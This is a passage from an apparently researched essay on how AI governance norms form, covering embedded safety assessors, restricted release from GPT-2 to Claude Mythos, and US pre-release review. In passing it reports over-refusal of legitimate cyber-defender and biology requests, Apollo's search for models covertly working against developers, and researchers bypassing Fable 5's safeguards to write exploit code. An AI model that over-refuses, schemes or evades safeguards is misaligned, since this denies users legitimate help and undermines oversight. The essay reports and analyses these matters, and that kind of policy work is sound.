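Early practice also left some questions open. In the 1969 case, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that custom required neighbours to divide a shared shelf along a line equally distant from both coasts, as the 1958 convention provided. West Germany had not ratified the convention. The court found too little evidence that states outside the convention drew such lines because they felt obliged to, so it refused to impose the method on West Germany. After 24 years, practice had established that coastal states own the resources of their shelves, but not how neighbouring states should draw the boundary between them. People who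 want AI rules written in advance could fairly cite this case, because developers may come to agree that dangerous models need testing long before they agree on how much testing is enough.

### How large a committed minority has to be

Governments joined Truman because they gained by it. Experimenters have instead asked how many people have to insist on a new practice before a group gives up the old one. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues set up ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, the software paired participants at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face. Each person typed a name for it, and the two earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only what their own partners had chosen, but every group soon settled on a single name.

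The researchers then added confederates who used a different name whatever their partners did. Confederates made up roughly 15% to 35% of the group, depending on the trial. The old name survived when their share was below about 25%, but most of the group switched when it was 25% or higher, so a difference of one confederate could decide the outcome.

The well-known figure of 25% is specific to that experiment. In a 2011 computer model by Jierui Xie and colleagues, about 10% of a large population was enough, provided they never changed their minds. Studies of women in corporate leadership had suggested about 30%, and other estimates reached 40%. In Centola's own model, the threshold rises when people remember more past rounds, because recent experience then counts for less. The speed of the change, once it starts, is more consistent. Ye and Zino note that a convention usually gives way in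 far less time than it lasted. For almost a century, Spanish writers preferred to spell the word for "only" as "sólo" rather than "solo", then quickly switched back to "solo" in the 2010s.

### The threshold among five developers

The 1/*p* threshold from the delay game, where *p* is the penalty for releasing while a rival delays, also applies to a larger industry. Suppose there are five developers, and each one's payoff is the average of its results against its four rivals. Delaying then does at least as well as releasing once the share of rivals that delay reaches 1/*p*.

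| Penalty | Share of rivals that must delay | Rivals needed, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 3 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 33% | 2 |
| 4 | 25% | 1 |

With a penalty of 2 and two rivals delaying, the developer gets 1.5 whether it delays or releases, so it is indifferent. If a third rival delays, the developer gets 2.25 by delaying and 1.75 by releasing.

The table also shows how many developers would have to commit to delaying first. If the penalty is 2 and one developer delays unconditionally, each of the other four would earn 0.75 by delaying and 1.25 by releasing, so they release. The committed developer gets 0, when it could have had 1 by releasing with the rest. If a second developer commits, the other three would earn the same either way, and a slight preference for caution is enough to make them delay. A penalty of 2 therefore requires commitments from two of the five developers,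 or 40% of the industry. If customers and officials raise the penalty to 4, one developer, or 20%, is enough.

Centola's 25% figure doesn't apply here, and it is a coincidence that one of four rivals is also 25%. Participants in the experiment had no stake in which name was adopted, and the confederates lost nothing by holding out, whereas a developer that holds back a model gives up revenue and its rivals gain from its restraint. Participants also met partners at random and knew little about the rest of the group. Developers watch each other closely and can work out how their own choice will affect the others, so one might release early because it expects the rest to wait.

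Averages also mean less in a group of five. In a large population, a few stubborn or careless people make little difference, and the share of adopters can rise smoothly. Among five developers, one chief executive's change of mind can move that share by 20 percentage points. The calculation also gives each rival the same weight, but a delay by the market leader probably changes expectations more than one by the smallest firm. The threshold is useful for seeing how penalties and expectations trade off, but much less useful as a forecast.

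### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two developers went through the early stages of this process in about two months. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace at which models improve. The first step of his plan was to place evaluators inside the companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same in response, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Both companies also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* (2026).

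Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. It said it should answer to someone for its safety work but couldn't publish everything, since some details would help malicious users or competitors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison gives the audience a familiar standard of competence, though Anthropic concedes it is imperfect. Anthropic chose METR itself, whereas regulators choose a bank's examiners. In Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), experts raise the same concern about both companies.

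OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR is examining misbehaviour in one large training run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). Apollo's terms are the most detailed of the four, so they are the best ones to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

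| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, during a four-month assessment |
| Access to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
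| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories fixed beforehand; METR may publicly dispute a cut | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |

Apollo has some protection because, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce has less freedom. Its first assessment lasts six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR works at both companies, but its role at OpenAI is much narrower, although it sets its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the scope was smaller than METR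 had proposed in October.

Critics immediately compared the terms with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of the promise. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired call the agreements a retreat from it.

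These complaints are better evidence of a voluntary commitment than of a norm, because the critics mostly judged Altman by what he had said himself. But he made that commitment in response to Anthropic, so Anthropic's first move indirectly influenced the standard they applied.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it hopes to help establish them. Lawyers would give such a statement considerable weight. According to the International Law Commission, a state can cancel the effect of its own practice by saying at the time that no rule requires that practice. Acting to fulfil a treaty also does not by itself show that a state accepts a custom, and OpenAI linked its assessments to the White House agreement. ITPro sees political pressure behind the assessments, while Mowshowitz thinks nobody forced the company. On either reading, OpenAI has imitated Anthropic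 without accepting that it was obliged to.

Anthropic's own practice is recent and uneven. METR had already examined part of the company's February 2026 risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to omit it. The October terms are a clear improvement because they let METR challenge redactions in public. But METR is the only evaluator with such full access. Reuters reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish.

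A rival could therefore cite Anthropic as a precedent for either strict or weak terms. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also promised independent evaluations. If one of them admits assessors on terms like Transluce's and nobody complains, later developers will find it easier to treat the weaker terms as the default.

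## Restricted release from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

Outside assessors have worked inside frontier developers for only about two months, which is too short to tell whether the practice will last. Restricted release has a longer record. OpenAI restricted its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, then published the full model within nine months. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model that could break into computers. Eight months later, both companies still vet the people who use their strongest hacking tools.

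### GPT-2 and the nine-month experiment

GPT-2 wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages, and it could continue a story or news article for several paragraphs in a matching style. But OpenAI estimated that only about half of the model's attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, and noticed that it sometimes described fires burning under water.

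OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published a paper and a version about a twelfth of the size. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first while people discussed what the rules should be.

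OpenAI then published larger versions in stages. It measured their size in parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights.

| 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Published the paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Gave the two larger versions to selected partners and published samples from all four |
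| August | 774 million | Reported on the first six months and published a standard agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published the full model and a tool for detecting its output |

Many machine-learning researchers disliked the decision. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they suspected OpenAI of creating hype and complained that it was damaging academic openness by making its results harder to check. People who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased that someone had started the discussion, even if this model was not especially risky. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for releasing the model and noted that even OpenAI did not claim to be sure of its concern. But The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, at a time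 when people relied heavily on social media for the truth.

The researchers' objection was harder to overcome because they already had a norm of publishing their work, and OpenAI was asking them to accept an exception that put them at a disadvantage.

Some developers did follow OpenAI. Hugging Face and the team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute both held back large models, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. AI21 explained that this version was equivalent in size to the public versions of GPT-2 and of Grover, the Washington team's model. OpenAI's decision had become a precedent, since a later developer was measuring its own release against it. But AI21 had copied a size limit that OpenAI itself raised a few weeks later.

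Conor Leahy, a student, came closest to breaking the practice when he announced that he had reproduced the full model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after discussions with OpenAI and other researchers, partly because of the social norms he might set for later releases of dangerous technology, according to *Pretrained AI Models* (2019). The episode suggests that persuasion can work, but it was a weak test of restraint because his copy turned out to perform worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, which was already public. *Pretrained AI Models* concluded that norms among the producers of such models made self-regulation inadequate.

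### What OpenAI learned from the stages

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It had also enlisted four universities and institutes to study the model. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples. OpenAI thought a practical detector of GPT-2's text would have to be at least 99.9% accurate, but existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine articles would raise 50,000 false alarms for every million genuine articles it checked.

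OpenAI said these results made it more cautious about releasing language models. It announced the results in the same post as the release of the 774-million-parameter version, and said it planned to release the largest version within a few months unless a partner's findings or actual misuse changed its mind.

Readers in a Cornell study gave the full GPT-2 model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. The small increase after August made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model, but most of the total increase had come with the August release. A developer that compares each stage only with the one before can reach full release through a series of small steps without ever deciding that the total risk is acceptable.

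Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown they could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Others had by then released larger models, so withholding the last version protected very little. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

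CSET concluded that researchers had not agreed on firm norms in 2019, which seems right. A few developers imitated OpenAI, but nobody came to rely on large models staying private the way the hospital in the earlier example relied on lists of failed tests, so no one could complain of a loss when the larger models came out.

### From staged release to structured access

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, each of which made the weights of a larger model permanently public. Most commercial models since then have stayed on their developers' servers, and "staged release" has come to mean offering a model to a few users first and to more people later. OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 followed this pattern. The newer meaning is vaguer, since a company can call almost any limited preview a stage without saying what it hopes to learn or what would make it stop the rollout.

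In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named this way of offering AI, in which the developer lets people use a model as a tool without giving them the information they would need to rebuild or alter it. Structured access requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. For instance, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients can turn away users who plan to do that, instead of removing medical material from the training data. Controls on modification and reproduction prevent users from removing those limits or building a copy without them.

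Shevlane argues that withholding selected information cannot limit a model to good uses. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the final piece of code that made it produce text, because its output was often offensive. The chatbot didn't work without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it. A hosted model avoids this problem because the developer keeps control over how people use it.

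OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of restricted access. From 2020, approved users could use it through a web page or an API, and anyone building a product on it needed OpenAI's approval. Shevlane notes that OpenAI had commercial reasons for this as well as fears about disinformation. A company that charges for each use has to keep the weights private anyway. The spread of paid interfaces is therefore poor evidence that developers had accepted a safety norm, because most would have chosen the same arrangement to earn money.

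Developers that wanted something other than usage fees often published their model weights instead. Solaiman found in 2023 that large companies tended to keep powerful systems closed, while organisations founded on openness released theirs. Stability AI, Meta and later the Chinese developer of Kimi published weights for major models. They were following researchers' older norm of openness, which the GPT-2 experiment had not displaced. But developers that kept their weights private now had user accounts, monitoring and the ability to cut off users, which made it much easier to restrict a dangerous model when they later developed one.

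### The decision to withhold Mythos Preview

Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. Before making the model widely available to staff on 24 February 2026, the company spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems, the first time it had run such a check on a model. In later tests the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public.

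Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to restrict the release of Claude Mythos, and the company says in a footnote to the model's *System Card* (2026) that the decision did not stem from that policy. Under the policy, it had assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned behaviour and automated research, and had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. Anthropic held the model back because of the danger of hacking.

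People who think norms grow from early acts can point out that Anthropic responded to a danger its rules did not cover. But since no rule required the restriction, Anthropic could also have released the model without breaking its rules, and its competitors could not know in advance which it would do.

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give the model to defenders before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and the terms limited all of them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125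 per million output tokens.

Like OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic presented its decision as something others could build on. It invited other AI companies to help set industry standards and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview, but it wanted to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. It planned to try those safeguards on a less risky model first.

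The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave outsiders a way to check the company's account of the model. The institute, a UK government body, found that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed any such exercise before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

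### Security experts, officials and customers

The software developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Security experts took the danger seriously but doubted that the restriction would delay it for long. In Briefly's *Scoop*, a digest of early coverage, Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said that models could already find flaws in older software and nobody could stop them. Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks expected a comparable model to be available within weeks or months, while Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike called Mythos a wake-up call. Whitmore and Meyers work for Glasswing partners that sell protection against hackers, so they had some interest in warning of the danger.

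Most of the pressure on Anthropic came from organisations that wanted access. According to Axios, they spent two months lobbying for it. European finance officials wanted access too, and eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's caution with OpenAI's readiness to serve vetted European users. Lobbying to become an approved user meant accepting, at least for the time being, that access would be restricted. In 2019, by contrast, critics had said that OpenAI should not hold a model back at all.

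On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. It said that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Many of the new organisations supplied power, water, healthcare or communications, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools, far more than a company could choose one by one.

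### How OpenAI and Anthropic reached the same arrangement

OpenAI already had a programme for this purpose, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it had introduced in February, two months before Anthropic's announcement. By 7 April it was preparing to release a model similar to Mythos through the programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). A week later it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer requests, to the highest tiers of vetted users.

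In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI rejected the idea of deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves". It preferred identity checks and objective criteria, which it hoped to automate, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the wider programme. It also thought its existing safeguards were good enough to keep the standard models generally available. OpenAI was therefore restricting a specially permissive version, whereas Anthropic had withheld an entire model from general release.

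Anthropic moved much closer to OpenAI's arrangement on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to organisations that already had access to Mythos Preview. A week earlier, it had said that highly robust safeguards against misuse did not yet exist at Anthropic or, as far as it knew, anywhere else. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable's safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for people who regard the company's warnings as marketing, because of how quickly it reversed its position.

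| 2026 | Restricted model | Who could use it | Standard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | None |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Highest tiers of vetted defenders | GPT-5.4 |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | GPT-5.5 |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Organisations with access to Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 |
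| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Vetted defenders | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security and life-science organisations | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Anthropic's lead in AI hacking ability lasted about a month. A source told Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with Mythos, though one major test had put Mythos narrowly ahead (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026).

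Safeguards on the standard versions created demand for the restricted ones. Frontier models often refused legitimate requests from cyber defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic had to adjust Fable 5's biology safeguards because they blocked too many harmless questions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications now automatically send flagged cybersecurity questions to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Claude Opus 5. Professionals whose work suffers can apply for looser limits.

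Glasswing began with a chosen group of large organisations. In October Anthropic divided its own vetting programme for security teams into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. Teams can now apply to use advanced hacking abilities on several models, including some that anyone can buy. Mythos 5.2 has the same starting price as Fable 5.2, less than a third of the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview.

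### Restricted release in December 2026

Both companies now sell a frontier model with safeguards and give a less guarded version only to people they have vetted. The broader practice Anthropic announced in April, withholding a whole class of model from the public, has not spread, and Anthropic itself stopped after two months.

In such a small group, a norm would need the support of nearly all developers, and even the narrower practice lacks that. The clear cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the four substantive closed-weight providers that Interconnects counts. Developers that publish a model's weights cannot restrict it in this way.

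The two companies seem to expect restraint from others. Anthropic asked the rest of the industry to help set standards, and warned in June that other companies might soon release similar models without safeguards. That warning is partly a prediction, but it also implies that releasing them this way would be wrong. OpenAI has put more emphasis on giving access to as many legitimate defenders as possible. The clearest outside demand for restraint came from the US government, which asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 before its release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American AI company.

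Both companies gave reasons when they loosened access. OpenAI pointed to identity checks and its existing safeguards, and Anthropic said it had built the Fable models with safeguards so that it could offer Mythos-level abilities more widely. Neither argued that anyone should be able to buy a hacking model without safeguards. Bicchieri holds that people's excuses reveal the rule they have in mind. On that view, this is the best evidence that a norm is forming, though both companies would probably have explained a new product in any case.

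Nobody knows yet what consequences a company would face for breaking the norm of restricted release, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has offered its least guarded model to everyone. Political reactions so far give little guidance on which releases Washington would punish. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, it met much less resistance than Anthropic had with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) says the model rivalled Mythos in capability.

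Restricted release also looks less like a norm when we ask, as Bicchieri does, what each company would do if the others stopped. OpenAI began vetting users before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Anthropic held back its model without waiting for a promise from OpenAI, so each seems to have had enough reason of its own to restrict release. For now, the practice looks like a habit the two companies share, along with some of the expectations that could turn it into a norm.

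### Why the practice lasted longer than in 2019

In 2019 OpenAI could only forecast harm, and after nine months it had found no strong evidence of any. Anthropic could cite specific software flaws that Mythos Preview had found. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The software's maintainers could check these findings themselves, and had fixed the flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

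External testing also gave clearer evidence of danger in 2026 than it had for GPT-2. OpenAI's academic partners had measured how believable GPT-2's text was, but even a high score left open how much damage believable text would do. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos Preview took over a simulated network, which supported Anthropic's description of the danger. The tests could not establish that giving the model to 50 organisations first would make anyone safer.

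The number of capable rivals probably mattered more than either. More than five groups replicated GPT-2 within six months, and even a student with donated computing power could make a serious attempt. Overwhelming evidence of danger might not have restrained all of them. In April 2026, the only developer known to be close behind Anthropic was OpenAI, which already had its own vetting programme. Keeping the strongest hacking models restricted for a while therefore required only two companies to hold back, whereas in 2019 any one of several groups could have ended the restriction on GPT-2.

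People also gave up less under restricted release in 2026. Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had never had the weights, so they lost none of the openness that researchers had defended in 2019. The partners, including Google, which trains frontier models itself, gained a head start and a large amount of free computing. Organisations with privileged access have a reason to support the system that provides it, and OpenAI's 2019 experiment had created few such supporters.

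Those conditions may not last. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the AI Security Institute cut its estimate of how long cyber capabilities take to double from eight months to 4.7, and that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, a period that began this week. If one of them publishes its model's weights, anyone will be able to download the abilities that Anthropic and OpenAI offer only to vetted customers.

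## When a government request becomes the procedure

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their strongest hacking models. That month the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off some users of two models, then asked OpenAI to limit the release of a third. The government had no published procedure for doing either. By September, OpenAI's president was calling government testing of a new model "standard".

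| 2026 | Event | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to offer models for review | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic disables both for everyone | Legal order |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | Request |
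| 26 June | Some US organisations get Mythos 5 back | Partial lifting of the legal order |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls; Fable 5 returns the next day | End of the legal order |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | No permission needed, according to the White House |
| 4 August | Officials show companies the finished review framework, which they do not plan to publish | Voluntary |
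| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra after government review | Voluntary |

Anthropic and OpenAI already had federal testing agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An order from President Biden had also required developers to send the government their safety test results, but President Trump rescinded it on his first day in office in January 2025. Anthropic's voluntary work with the government outlasted the order, and by June 2026 it had continued for nearly two years.

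### Executive Order 14409

The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer could ask whether its model was covered, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. Officials' access comes before the release to those partners, so the public might wait more than 30 days.

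In May, Trump abandoned a draft with a 90-day window, and an early unsigned version would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

A developer could therefore ignore the framework without breaking any law. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that this could leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part, and that 30 days might not be long enough to find the risks. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, predicted that participation would be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and invite national security scrutiny.

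### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received its order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after releasing the two models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. It required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government relied on export controls, which it normally uses to stop sensitive goods and technology from leaving the country. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation.

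The order did not cover American users, but they also lost access to both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this posed no special danger. When it repeated the work, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so people with access to the report could check its findings.

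Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. The company says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the suspension made the model unavailable for 19 days and led to a fairly small improvement in safety.

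### What the government asked of OpenAI

Axios reported that the request to OpenAI came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

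Accounts differ on how much control the government had. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios reported that the government had approved the partners. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that customers had to be cleared, though OpenAI described a process in which it sent names and the government gave feedback. A government that approves customers can keep a company out of the market, which it cannot do if it only receives a list of them.

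The restrictions ended with the same ambiguity. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light" for a broad launch, after testing by CAISI and meetings with OpenAI's technical staff. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. But a week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that officials worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports.

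Lutnick's statement is easier to defend because a legal order was in force against Fable 5 and the government had to decide whether to lift it. No such order applied to GPT-5.6, but a source told Axios that Lutnick had wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" that model too. Officials seem to have spoken as if both models needed government permission, although they had a legal basis for this only with Fable 5.

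It is unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. Two weeks earlier, the government had ordered the best models of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, off the market, so OpenAI had reason to fear a similar order. But Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic, so this fear can't explain all of its cooperation. It may explain why OpenAI accepted tighter restrictions than it had expected.

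### Compliance under protest

Both companies complied but objected. Anthropic would have broken the law by refusing, so its compliance is poor evidence that it accepted the practice. OpenAI was answering a request, and people could more easily have read its compliance as consent, so it had more need to put an objection on record.

OpenAI wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. It said it was going along with the process because that was the best route to a broad release within weeks. An international lawyer looking for a custom would want to see a sense of duty, but OpenAI gave a reason of convenience and had denied having such a duty, much as a persistent objector would.

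OpenAI's objection was narrower than the phrase "long-term default" suggests, because it concerned one feature of the procedure. Sam Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral. OpenAI also wanted to work with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

Anthropic took a similar position. It thought a narrow way around a model's safeguards did not justify withdrawing a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and warned that applying that standard across the industry would halt new releases. But it believed the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to any model that materially advanced capabilities relevant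 to national security, let them test both the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help.

Protest of this kind can keep others from citing a company's compliance as agreement, but it cannot stop them from treating the episode as the new standard. That happened almost at once, on the basis of two cases. The source who spoke to Axios about GPT-5.6 said, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber." The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, called it a "new standard policy" and expected every model with similar abilities to go through something like it, though he thought the policy was terrible.

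OpenAI's protest may still have influenced which parts of the June arrangement survived. Government testing before release, which neither company opposed, happened again with OpenAI's next major model. Customer-by-customer approval, which Altman disliked, is harder to find in public accounts of that release. But the executive order provides for officials to help choose early partners, and they could do so privately.

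The White House also denied that any rule existed. When the company says a practice should not become the default and the government says nobody needs its permission, neither is claiming that the practice is a duty. Developers may still keep following it to avoid the possible consequences of stopping.

### The case for reviewing models before release

Review before release gives officials time to find dangerous uses of a model before attackers do. The Congressional Research Service compares it to controls on lasers, sensors and other technologies with both civilian and military uses. De Mooy (2026) criticizes the new framework in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, but accepts that such review is reasonable in principle, since governments have reviewed such technologies for decades. A government may also know about threats that a developer doesn't,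 and it doesn't lose sales during testing.

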